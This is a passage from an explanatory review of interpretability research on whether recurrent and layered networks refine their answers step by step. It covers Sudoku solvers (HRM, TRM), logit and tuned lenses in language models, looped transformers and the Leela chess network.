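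### Wrong answers that attract the state

For one puzzle classed as a non-trivial success, Ren and Liu started HRM from many points on a plane containing the correct fixed point and the wrong one. Each fixed point attracted nearby states, with a clear boundary between the two regions. HRM solved the puzzle in one or two segments when it started on the correct side of the boundary, but otherwise it stayed near the wrong point for a long and variable time, sometimes permanently.

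They then scored the decoded grids by counting rule conflicts:

E = Σ max(0, count − 1), summed over the nine digits in every row, column and box

E counts the extra copies of digits in a grid, so a row with three 5s adds 2 and a legal grid scores 0. The false attractor was a shallow local minimum of E. Along a straight line from there to the correct fixed point, E rose slightly and then fell to zero.

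E can be computed without a label, unlike the training loss, so a network could in principle be minimising it. Ren and Liu hypothesise this but warn that it would be premature to call HRM an optimiser of E. A single landscape plotted on one plane cannot show that the segments lower E along the way. The claim about gradients would also require a smooth substitute for E, similar to the semidefinite relaxation used for logic formulas.

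### The guessing interpretation

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM "guesses", meaning it settles on the first fixed point it meets, whether right or wrong, and has no strategy for searching further. If so, more attempts should help. Adding noise to the hidden state usually disrupted it, so they varied the attempts in two other ways. They swapped the digits of each puzzle to make nine equivalent versions, and they used ten copies of the network saved at different points in training. They chose the final answer by majority vote among the runs that HRM's stopping mechanism had ended before the limit.

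| Method | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with easier puzzles in training |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved networks | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Relabelled digits | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The rise from 55.0 to 96.9 per cent shows that HRM's failures depend heavily on arbitrary details of the starting conditions. A puzzle with its digits swapped is logically the same puzzle, and HRM had trained on such swaps. But, as with NeuroSAT's restarts, the gain doesn't show which method the network uses, because gradient descent on an objective with many local minima would benefit too. The stopping mechanism also contributes to the gain, because it learns to predict whether a grid is correct and filters out some bad attempts.

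The same methods raised accuracy on mazes from 74.5 to 93.3 per cent. HRM behaved differently there, nearly always finding a successful path in the first few segments, and most failures came from instability rather than false attractors.

### Running TRM for 512 segments

A wrong grid after 16 segments could mean that the network is stuck or that it needs more time. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the same loop in trained TRMs for 512 segments on 1,000 especially hard puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme test set.

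| Network | Solved by segment 16 | Solved by segment 512 | Share of early failures solved later |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM with attention | 59.2% | 87.5% | 283 of 408 |
| TRM with MLP | 74.4% | 91.9% | 175 of 256 |

These counts include every puzzle that the network solved at least once, but it rarely lost a solution. The attention model kept 859 of its 875 solutions throughout and lost the other 16 but later recovered them, while the MLP model never lost one. A longer run also helped the single-state network of Glass and colleagues, which rose from 91.2 to 96.7 per cent on the full test set when they ran it for 64 segments instead of 16.

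By the usual measure, the number of backtracks a conventional solver needs, the puzzles solved late were no harder than those solved earlier. For the attention model, the median was 27 for puzzles solved by segment 16, 24 for those solved later and 20 for those never solved. Different puzzles are apparently hard for TRM than for a backtracking program.

To see what happens at the moment of solution, Krishna and colleagues aligned the runs so that time zero for each puzzle was the segment with the first correct grid. Without this alignment, averaging runs that jump at different segments, such as 20 and 200, would produce a gentle slope, as it does for the average loss.

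For the attention model's late solvers, the answer state changed by a median of 24 per cent of its length in the segment before the solution and by 88 per cent in the solving segment. The change in the solving segment was the largest up to that point in 99.3 per cent of these runs, and movement then fell by more than a factor of ten. Before the solution, movement stayed roughly constant and did not gradually settle. New digits appearing in the grid do not fully explain the spike, because earlier segments also changed digits with much smaller updates.

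### Stable along the path, unstable to the side

Krishna and colleagues also used the Jacobian of a whole segment to measure how small disturbances grow or shrink. In solved states of the attention model, a disturbance along the direction in which the state was already moving typically shrank to between 0.25 and 0.31 of its size by segment 512. In unsolved states, such a disturbance roughly doubled. Even in solved states, a disturbance in some other direction grew about 27-fold in a single segment. Every state they examined, in both models, had at least one expanding direction.

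A solved state can survive this if the expansion does not repeat. Consider a Jacobian with rows (0.3, 20) and (0, 0.3). A disturbance along the first axis shrinks to 0.3 times its size at every step. A disturbance of size 1 along the second axis grows to about 20, then shrinks to 12, 5.4, 2.2 and 0.8, and keeps shrinking. Krishna and colleagues didn't test whether TRM works in this way, but the attention model showed a similar pattern. A disturbance in the worst direction grew about 28-fold at first, then shrank to about a tenth of its original size after 16 segments. In the MLP model it grew less, to 6.6 times its original size, but after 16 segments it was typically still 1.9 times its original size.

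This conflicts with the claim that each segment is a plain gradient step. Such a step has a symmetric Jacobian, and a symmetric matrix that stretches a direction 27-fold when applied once stretches it 27² = 729-fold when applied twice. Near a resting state, where the Jacobian hardly changes, the disturbance would keep growing. The disturbances in TRM die away or stay small, so its Jacobian cannot be symmetric there. A looser connection to optimisation remains possible. Each segment contains 21 calls to the network, and if these were alternating descent steps on the answer and working states, their combined Jacobian would not generally be symmetric. The Jacobian could also be symmetric under a different metric.

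### Guessing or unfinished computation

The studies agree that single runs go through a long unproductive stretch and then suddenly reach a solution, which lasts on hard puzzles. They disagree about why some runs fail. If a failed run has settled at a wrong fixed point, its state should barely change, and running it longer should not help because the updates are deterministic. If the computation is unfinished, the state should still be changing, and a longer run should help. In TRM, the states of unsolved runs were still changing a lot at segment 16, and more than two thirds of these runs later succeeded. Wrong fixed points therefore explain most TRM failures poorly, though they may better explain failures in HRM, which has a different design and training method.

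The word "unfinished" suggests progress, but a late solution does not prove that the network was making any. A network that moved at random between candidate grids would also solve more puzzles in 512 segments than in 16. If every puzzle had the same small chance of being solved in each segment, the network would solve a roughly constant share of the remaining puzzles per segment. The attention model solved 68 of its 408 remaining puzzles between segments 17 and 32, or about 1.1 per cent of the unsolved ones per segment. At that rate, only one or two would have been left at segment 512, but 125 were. The chance of success must therefore vary between puzzles or fall during a run, and neither possibility shows that the network builds on its earlier work.

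A better test would restart a run from a fresh state at segment 100 and compare it with an uninterrupted run. The uninterrupted run should finish sooner on average if the first 100 segments made progress, but not if they were unrelated guesses.

The failed drafts contain some useful information. For another attention model, Krishna and colleagues let a backtracking program choose among the four digits the network scored highest for each blank. The program solved 223 of the 469 puzzles the network had failed. When it could choose among only the top two or three digits, it solved hardly any more puzzles than the network alone, so the drafts were still badly wrong in places.

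### Interventions on HRM's states

Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion from Ren and Liu, describing HRM as "iterative refinement" that takes account of the puzzle's rules. When they set its high-level state to zero after the first segment of a run, the share of correct cells fell by 6.8 percentage points. Doing so in the last segment reduced it by 26 points. Freezing the high-level state from near the start reduced it by 9.1 points, and freezing it later had a smaller effect. Freezing the low-level state had almost no effect.

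They also found that putting a later high-level state into an earlier segment slightly improved accuracy, while putting an earlier state into a later segment lowered it. These results are averages over puzzles, so they are open to Ren and Liu's objection to the average loss. A later state is more likely to come from a run that has already jumped to the solution, which alone would make it more useful. Repeating the experiment on puzzles that HRM has not yet solved would show whether the state improves during the plateau.

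Patching between puzzles gives more direct evidence that later computation uses the draft in the high-level state. When this state was replaced with the one from another puzzle, HRM's output shifted towards the other puzzle's given digits and overwrote some of the original puzzle's given digits, even though these were still in the input.

Linear probes detected with about 88 per cent accuracy whether a cell broke the rule for its row, column or box. But removing the probe's direction from the state did no more damage than removing a random direction. HRM may store this information in several places, so losing one copy may do no harm. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that HRM uses this information to reduce conflicts.

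### Plateaus in gradient descent

A sudden solution does not rule out gradient descent, which can also stall and then move quickly. For example, the objective ½(x² − y²) has a saddle point at the origin, where it rises along x and falls along y. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.1. Starting from (1, 0.001), the objective soon falls from 0.5 to almost zero and stays there for dozens of steps. Then y grows large enough to lower the objective noticeably, and by about the 73rd step the objective has reached −0.5 and is falling fast.

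Step length helps to distinguish this kind of stall from others. In this example, the steps shrink from 0.1 to about 0.004 in the middle of the plateau, because the gradient nearly vanishes there. TRM's state moves much more during its plateaus. At segment 16, the attention model's working state was changing by a median of 76 per cent of its length per segment on puzzles it solved late, against 2.5 per cent on puzzles it had already solved. This does not look like slow descent past a saddle, but it could still be descent with steps that are too long, which bounce from side to side of a valley without getting lower. HRM's state lingers near a single point, which is closer to the saddle picture, but Ren and Liu established the lingering mainly from two-dimensional projections.

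In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) found saddle points in several recurrent networks, including one for Sudoku and a small looped language model fine-tuned on arithmetic puzzles. They varied the starting state over a fine grid on a random plane and measured how long the network took to settle. On hard puzzles, neighbouring starting states could lead to very different settling times, and the map of these times showed new detail as they zoomed in, like a fractal. Slow runs passed close to saddle points, where the state decoded to nearly correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with repeated digits.

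They also followed a small network as it learned to solve systems of eight equations whose unknowns could be 0, 1 or 2. Early in training, the network had many stable fixed points, most of them wrong. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong ones lost their stability and became saddles, and accuracy rose abruptly. This could reconcile the accounts of HRM and TRM, because the same nearly correct grid could be a permanent trap in a poorly trained network and only a delay in a better one. The study is less informative about how common permanent traps are, because Lai and colleagues excluded cases where fewer than 90 per cent of the starting states led to the same answer.

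Fractal patterns don't settle whether the networks optimise. A smooth gradient flow could not produce the chaotic motion that usually causes them, because it can never return to a point it has left. But methods that take finite steps can produce fractals, and Newton's method does so even when finding the three complex cube roots of 1.

### Training correct answers to be attractors

Huang and colleagues tried to remove false attractors through training. Their Equilibrium Reasoner is a TRM with two changes. Each training run starts from a random state instead of a fixed one, so the network learns to reach the solution from many starting points. Each update also includes a little noise, which helps the state leave weak false attractors.

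They ran each puzzle from 512 random starts and sorted the puzzles by the results. Some puzzles had no correct attractor, so neither more segments nor more starts helped. Others had a correct attractor alongside wrong ones, or a correct one that few starts reached, and for these, trying a new start helped most. In the best case, nearly every start led to the solution, and extra segments reliably brought the state closer to it.

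At the usual 16 segments, the changes raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme only from 84.8 to 86.4 per cent. With more computation, accuracy reached 93.0 per cent using 64 segments, and 99.8 per cent using 128 random starts of 64 segments each. Huang and colleagues chose the run with the smallest residual, ‖F(h, x) − h‖, which measures how much another update would change the state. This method doesn't use the rules of Sudoku. In an ordinary TRM, it could do worse than a majority vote, because a state can also settle on a wrong answer. After the new training, it matched or beat the vote.

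The residual is a candidate for the objective because the network could compute it without a label, and lower values went with fewer errors. But a small residual means only that the state has nearly stopped changing, so a falling residual is just another description of the network settling. It also does not require the grids to improve along the way. A run that spent 60 segments on a wrong grid, jumped to the solution and stopped there would end with as small a residual as a run that corrected a few cells at a time.

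## Language models, ordinary and looped

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. In an ordinary language model, the output layer is trained only on the state after the last layer, unlike in the Sudoku networks, where it is trained on the state after every segment. Whether a language model's earlier states seem to hold a draft prediction therefore depends heavily on the method used to decode them.

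### The logit lens

The largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 48 layers and keeps a vector of 1,600 numbers for every token. After the last layer, a matrix turns this vector into a score, or logit, for each of 50,257 possible next tokens, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied these two steps to the vectors from every layer.

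The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense. The next layers gave guesses of roughly the right kind, such as the right part of speech, and by the middle layers the network's final answer was usually among the top candidates. In a passage about GPT-3, the lens completed "an aut" with "oreceptor" at earlier layers and with the correct "oregressive" at later ones. After "model with 175", it gave "million" and then a comma as the final prediction, but the actual next word was "billion". The lens thus shows the hidden state approaching the network's own answer, which may be wrong.

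Some predictions appeared much later. When a sentence repeated an earlier phrase and the next word had to be "plasma" again, the correct word ranked low at the predicting position until the last few layers. GPT-2 already had the word available, since the lens showed it well preserved in the vectors at its first occurrence.

The post also suggests that the lens works because residual connections, which GPT-2 also has, favour a single format throughout the network, and because training usually penalises the sum of the squared weights. If a layer's effect is proportional to its weights, ten changes of 0.1 incur a tenth of the penalty of one change of 1. Training therefore tends to spread any computation over many layers, so a prediction that emerges gradually does not by itself show that later layers correct earlier ones.

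### The tuned lens

A network could rotate all its vectors in one layer and rotate them back later without changing its output, but the logit lens would show nonsense in between. Real models have milder versions of this problem. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M the lens often just returned the input token in more than half of the layers. In an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. The lens was also biased towards certain tokens. For most layers of GPT-Neo, its average token probabilities differed from the network's final ones by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between a small and a large Pythia model.

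They identified two causes. The remaining layers may add a vector that is far from zero on average, which the lens leaves out, and the directions that carry information drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The vector b represents the average contribution of the remaining layers, and the matrix A converts the state into the format that the output layer uses. Each layer has its own A and b, which Belrose and colleagues trained to reproduce the network's final probabilities, not to predict the true next token. Training therefore doesn't reward the lens for finding facts that the network ignores. Like any probe, though, the lens can produce an answer at a layer where the network hasn't yet computed it.

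With this lens, predictions moved smoothly towards the final ones in models with up to 20 billion weights, and they tended to fit the text better with each layer. For layer 18 of a Pythia model, the researchers also found the directions in the state that most affect the lens's output, then erased them one at a time during a run. The effects on the lens's output and on the network's own output had a rank correlation of 0.89. The lens and the network therefore rely on much of the same information, though the network may not use it as a draft prediction.

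Predictions from later layers are not always better. When BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models received prompts with wrong worked examples, their final answers were no better than chance, while answers decoded 40 to 45 per cent of the way through the layers were more accurate. A similar lens applied to a chess network shows that it can find a correct move in an intermediate layer and then drop it.

Belrose and colleagues also repeated the ResNet gradient test on Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, the cosine between the update and the gradient of the loss was negative at least 95 per cent of the time, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. This alignment is far beyond chance for vectors with 8.4 million entries. As with the image classifiers, however, it shows only that the updates usually point slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, not that the layers compute a gradient.

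### Stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy without retraining, except that changes to the first layer ruined them. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Veit and colleagues had found much the same in ResNets and concluded that the blocks act like an ensemble, but Lad and colleagues propose that language models also work in four stages:

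1. The first layers join tokens into words and names.
2. Layers up to about the middle build features of the context, such as facts about a person the text mentions.
3. From about the middle onwards, many neurons each raise the probability of particular tokens.
4. The last layers mostly suppress tokens and features that are no longer useful.

On this account, the network mainly refines its next-token prediction only in its second half. Logit lens results support this, since the lens's output moved little towards the final prediction in the first half and then approached it quickly as neurons that promote tokens became common. Lad and colleagues also trained probes to predict from these neurons whether the next token would end in "-ing". Groups of neurons did better than any single one and sometimes better than the model itself, which suggests that the neurons work by something like a vote.

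The lack of progress in the first half is less certain, because the logit lens is least reliable there. The tuned lens sometimes shows a confident prediction in the early layers, such as when Pythia 12B processes the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, which it has probably memorised. Lad and colleagues note that the stages overlap and that their averages may hide differences between kinds of token.

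*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers draft predictions that favour frequent tokens, which later layers replace with ones that suit the context. Predictions of common function words settle earlier than those of content words and recalled facts. However, a tuned lens would favour frequent tokens even if the state held no draft, because it is trained to match the final probabilities, and without other information the best match is each token's average frequency.

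### Composing results or adjusting them

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether later layers build new results from those of earlier layers. They gave maths problems to Llama 3.1 70B, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Later contributions changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model but little when it was in the second half, although skipping a layer in the second half affected the output just as much.

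In another version, they skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the very top. The second-half layers therefore produce few intermediate results for later tokens to use. The halfway point is also roughly where the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction.

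Csordás and colleagues describe the second half as refining the predicted probabilities. But strict refinement requires later layers to use the draft, and this experiment suggests that they mostly don't. If skipping one late layer hardly changes what the following layers add, those layers are not responding to the change in the draft. Instead, they seem to contribute to the prediction independently. Still, each late layer changes the state only slightly, so skipping one is weak evidence of how the others would respond to a badly wrong draft.

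*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that the loss of language models falls in inverse proportion to their depth. This fits the voting picture, in which the network averages estimates from many layers, because the squared error of an average of independent, unbiased estimates falls in inverse proportion to their number.

If a model composed its results layer by layer, longer chains of reasoning should need later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in questions that required more facts or in harder maths problems, though they used only 20 examples for each level. In one arithmetic problem, they replaced a token's state with an uninformative average, one layer at a time. Replacing any number's state affected the result until about the middle of the network and hardly at all afterwards, whether the calculation needed that number early or late.

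They also fitted linear maps from the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one. Each layer matched best with the layer at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including versions trained for reasoning, all underuse their depth.

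Using the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found a somewhat different relationship between difficulty and depth. Pythia 12B tended to settle on an answer in later layers for inputs it had taken longer to learn in training, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks. Both findings can be true, because Belrose and colleagues measured when a single prediction stops changing, while Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer affects later tokens.

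### Two-hop questions

Naming the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands requires identifying the country first. A model that composes the two facts should represent India in some layer and New Delhi in a later one. This would be assembly rather than refinement, because India is not a rough version of New Delhi. A model that refined a draft might instead start with some other capital and correct it.

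*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found signs of composition in the model it studied. By layer 5, the intermediate answer (here, the country where the building stands) had a high probability at the position of the first relation. After that layer, the probability of the final answer rose at the position of the second relation.

Longer chains don't follow this order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) used a readout that inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model generate text from it. At the last token of two-hop questions, the intermediate answer became readable in the language model GPT-J at layer 7.8 on average, and the final answer at layer 8.4. In three-hop questions, the final answer became readable at layer 5.1, before the two intermediate answers at layers 9.9 and 10.8. GPT-J may have associated some questions directly with their answers. The averages may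 also cover different questions, because an answer that never becomes readable has no layer to include in the average.

Many models cannot reliably combine two facts in a single pass. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with birth years that a model could find only through a second person. Most models did little better than guessing. The largest models, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text, began to show the ability, but they mostly lost it when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. A model that writes out its reasoning can avoid the problem by finding the two facts one after the other.

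### Models that reuse their layers

Ordinary language models have only 6 to about 100 layers, so only finite-time versions of terms such as "attractor" apply to them, as Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*. Farid also found that training makes the layers of Pythia models stretch small disturbances more, whereas disturbances near an attractor should eventually shrink.

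Looped language models apply the same layers repeatedly, an idea that *Looped World Models* (2026) traces to the Universal Transformer of 2019. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compares four recent examples. Huginn, Ouro and Parcae had loops from the start of training, while the retrofitted Llama is an existing model with a loop added later.

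| Model | Layers before, inside and after the loop | Loops in training | Input supplied again in every loop | State over 128 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Parcae | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes | settles |
| Ouro | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | drifts |

Blayney and colleagues ran the models on 256 school maths problems and measured how far each layer's state was from the same layer's state in the 128th loop. In three of the models this distance quickly became small, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

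Even in a settled model, the state keeps changing from layer to layer, because each layer has its own fixed point. For example, suppose a loop consists of two layers acting on a single number. The first halves the number and adds 3, and the second halves the result. Starting from 0, the successive outputs are 3, 1.5, 3.75, 1.875, 3.94, 1.97 and so on. The first layer's output approaches 4 and the second's approaches 2. A full pass that starts at 2 rises to 4 and returns to 2. The settled language models trace similar cycles, with vectors in place of numbers.

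The states of a few tokens circle or slide steadily instead of settling. In Huginn, about 0.02 per cent of tokens in the maths problems did this, or 0.14 per cent when a long description of the assistant's character came before the problem. These figures depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye.

### Every loop repeats the stages

They also found that each loop goes through roughly the same stages as an entire ordinary model. Linear probes answered multiple-choice science questions best from the middle layers of the loop, while the logit lens did best towards the end of the loop. In the retrofitted Llama, the layers before and after the loop handle the first and last stages, and the loop repeats the middle ones.

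Ouro has no layers outside its loop, so each pass has to end in a form that the output layer can decode. The early layers of the next pass then convert the state out of this form, and logit lens accuracy falls before rising again. The model appears to produce an answer, break it down and produce a new version. To show that the new version depends on the old one, researchers would have to replace the answer between two passes without changing the rest of the state.

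Huginn provides better evidence of improvement, since its probe accuracy rose over about ten loops before levelling off. But its attention patterns don't resemble the stages of any ordinary model in the comparison. Blayney and colleagues suggest this is because Huginn rescales its state after every layer.

### Why some loops settle

The models that settle all use input injection, in which each pass through the loop receives the original input along with the current state. Without it, the prompt affects the loop only through the starting state. If every starting state then led to the same fixed point, all prompts would produce the same answer.

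For models that don't rescale their state between layers, one can write a loop as

h(t+1) = Ah(t) + Be + R(h(t), e)

Here e is the representation of the prompt, A and B are matrices, and R contains everything nonlinear. If we ignore R, the distance to the fixed point h* follows

h(t) − h* = Aᵗ(h(0) − h*)

Under the linear part alone, the state shrinks to zero from every starting point exactly when the spectral radius of the matrix A, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Without input injection, A is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is 1, so the linear part leaves the state unchanged.

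Blayney and colleagues measured a spectral radius of 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama and 0.45 and 0.52 for two other retrofitted models. At 0.48, the linear part alone would shrink a difference along an eigenvector to less than a thousandth of its size in ten loops. They report 0.24 for Huginn, but the formula doesn't strictly apply there because Huginn rescales its state. The condition also leaves out R, which could make a loop unstable even if A is stable.

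A controlled experiment supports the connection. It used small versions of Parcae in which a single number, ρ, replaced A, trained with at most 16 loops. With ρ = 0.25, the state remained stable and prediction quality stayed about the same for up to 128 loops. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

Measuring only the direction of the state can hide such growth. Among untrained networks without input injection, one design had a state that grew so long that each update barely changed its direction. The cosine similarity between its states was therefore high, which made the network appear to converge.

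### Convergence and better answers

A state can settle without becoming more useful. For example, a loop that halved every entry would settle at zero for any prompt. A settled state also doesn't have to minimise anything. The two-number spiral converges because its spectral radius, about 0.91, is below 1, yet it follows no gradient.

The cycles within each loop also rule out the version of the descent claim in which every layer lowers the same objective, because the state could not then return to its starting point after a full pass. An objective could still fall from one pass to the next until the state settles. But a few tokens have states that keep circling, and if those orbits truly repeat, no objective can fall on every pass.

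Whether extra loops improve the answers depends on the model. Blayney and colleagues cite earlier results in which Ouro got worse beyond its four training loops, while Huginn stayed the same or improved when run for longer than in training. Parcae's predictions improved up to about eight loops, its average in training, and then levelled off. *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers* (2026) describes Ouro's decline after its peak as overthinking and reports that limiting the size of the model's updates makes performance more stable.

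A model can also answer well without being near a fixed point. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) calls the value of fixed points "contested" and studies a model with 1.6 billion weights, trained with the same number of loops throughout. The model solved 50.6 per cent of a set of school maths problems, but only 21.2 per cent when its loops had to share the keys and values that attention uses. Sharing works if the states hardly change from loop to loop, so this model apparently needed different states in different loops. The paper favours fixed points mainly because they reduce the resources needed to train and run looped models.

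### Attractor Models

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, made convergence part of the design. In their Attractor Models, an ordinary transformer, the backbone, first proposes a prediction y(0) in vector form. A smaller transformer T then repeatedly revises it:

y(t+1) = T(y(t), y(0))

A numerical solver speeds up this process and stops when another revision would barely change the vector, or after a set number of steps. Every intermediate vector has the format that the output layer takes as input, so each can be read as a draft prediction. Training applies the loss only to the final prediction.

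Attractor Models with 140, 370 and 770 million weights predicted text better than ordinary transformers and Parcae models of the same sizes. At 140 million weights, the Attractor Model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 18.3, compared with 19.1 for Parcae and 21.5 for the ordinary transformer.

But the trained models hardly needed their loop. Their predictions were best after a single revision, and those the output layer made from y(0), before any revision, were nearly as good. Without its loop, the smallest model did at least as well as the Parcae model of the same size with eight loops. The solver needed fewer and fewer steps during training because the backbone's proposals moved closer to the fixed point.

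Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization and suggest that the loop acts as a teacher for the backbone. This is plausible, since the loss at the fixed point also trains the backbone, and the backbone can lower that loss by producing a better answer. In the largest model, nearly all of the improvement is already in the starting state and the loop changes that state little, so the good results are not evidence of stepwise refinement when the model runs.

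The starting state matters. In tests with 60-million-weight models, the solver needed an average of 8.4 steps from the backbone's proposal and 14.8 from all zeros. Perplexity was 34.1 and 43.9 respectively. If both starts led to the same fixed point, only the number of steps should differ. However, the researchers trained a separate model for each start, and with the zero start only 71 per cent of predictions converged in time, so the perplexity gap doesn't show that one model has several fixed points.

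Another version, built for Sudoku, has no backbone. With 27 million weights, it solved 91.4 per cent of Sudoku-Extreme. It starts from the same learned state for every puzzle, so the starting state cannot contain the answer, and the network has to construct it during the run.

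## A chess network that finds a move and then drops it

An intermediate answer is easier to judge in chess than in ordinary text, because a strong chess program can evaluate any move. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network's policy output gives every legal move a probability, and its value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Training fits the policy to the results of searches, so the network learns to predict those results in one pass.

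Researchers have studied the network with the search switched off. It is a transformer with 15 layers and one token for each of the 64 squares. A move's score depends only on the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. A slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

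### Looking ahead inside one pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the network considers future moves or only reacts to patterns on the current board. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a much smaller network doesn't. The solution to one puzzle has three moves: White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4.

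Their first test was activation patching. For each puzzle they altered the board slightly, for example by removing one pawn, so that the correct first move was no longer good. They then copied the vector of a single square in a single layer from the altered board's run into the original run. In layer 10, replacing the vector of the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, no other square lowered the log odds by more than 0.55.

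In a second test, Jenner and colleagues traced how this information reaches the first move. One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads connect squares that are a legal knight, bishop or rook move apart. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's landing square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. The network apparently uses these heads to compute what the piece could do from that square.

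Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the first move's. It was right 92 per cent of the time after layer 12, compared with 15 per cent for the same probe on an untrained network.

All these effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In 83 per cent of the puzzles it landed on the same square, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The study also followed only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that the network considers several lines. When two lines were promising, altering squares that mattered to one often made the network choose the other. The paper also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to decode and the results varied greatly with the type of puzzle.

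The rook's checkmate helps justify the knight move but is not a rough version of it, just as the intermediate answer to a two-hop question is not a rough version of the final answer. To look for refinement, we have to check which first move the network ranks highest after each layer.

### A move from every layer

The ordinary logit lens doesn't fit Leela, because the network rescales its state after every attention and feedforward operation, and the output layer was trained on states that have been through all of these rescalings. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) therefore passed the state through the later layers with the output of every attention and feedforward operation set to zero, leaving only the rescaling. The policy output then turns the 64 resulting vectors into a probability for every legal move. This lens has no trained parts. The researchers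 decided against a tuned lens because training it would tend to hide any disagreement between a middle layer and the final output.

The layers are numbered from 0 to 14. To measure quality, the policies read from each layer were entered in a tournament. Each policy played every other one from 200 standard openings, once with each colour. In the Elo system, a lead of 400 points means an expected score of about ten to one.

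| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the output) | 2268 |

Playing strength never falls from one layer to the next, and it rises in three phases. It gains about 77 points per layer up to layer 5, 18 per layer from layer 5 to layer 10, and almost 300 per layer after that, with the last layer adding 598.

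The order of the moves changes less regularly. On 10,000 positions from computer games, Sandmann and colleagues compared each layer's ranking of the legal moves with the final ranking. The correlation was slightly negative in early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, then rose sharply. Restricting the comparison to moves that some layer had placed in its top five made almost no difference. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, stayed roughly constant, so the network's preferences are about as definite in the middle layers as at the end, but they are for different moves. If the network settled on a shortlist early and then became more certain, the rankings would agree from early on and entropy would fall. The median probability of the move finally chosen does rise gradually through the layers, then faster at the end.

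In one puzzle that the network solves, its preferred move changes several times across the layers. Black has to sacrifice a knight on g3, after which a rook gives checkmate on h6. The knight move led after layer 6 with a probability of 27 per cent. A queen check that loses the queen overtook it in layers 9 and 10, reaching 49 per cent. The knight move led again after layer 11, fell behind a rook move after layer 12, and finished first with 88 per cent.

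### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the network ranks the correct first move highest after some intermediate layer but not at the output. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They kept only puzzles in which the network, once given the correct first move, finds the rest of the solution. The same pattern appeared in other Leela networks of different sizes.

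In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. The probability of this move was 88 per cent after layer 12, 31 per cent after layer 13 and 6 per cent at the output, where the top move was retreating the queen to c8. The capture was already the top move after layer 0, at 46 per cent. The network had almost certainly not computed the checkmate by then, and its early layers favour captures in general. Some forgotten solutions may therefore be lucky guesses, especially since the definition allows a correct guess at any of 14 layers.

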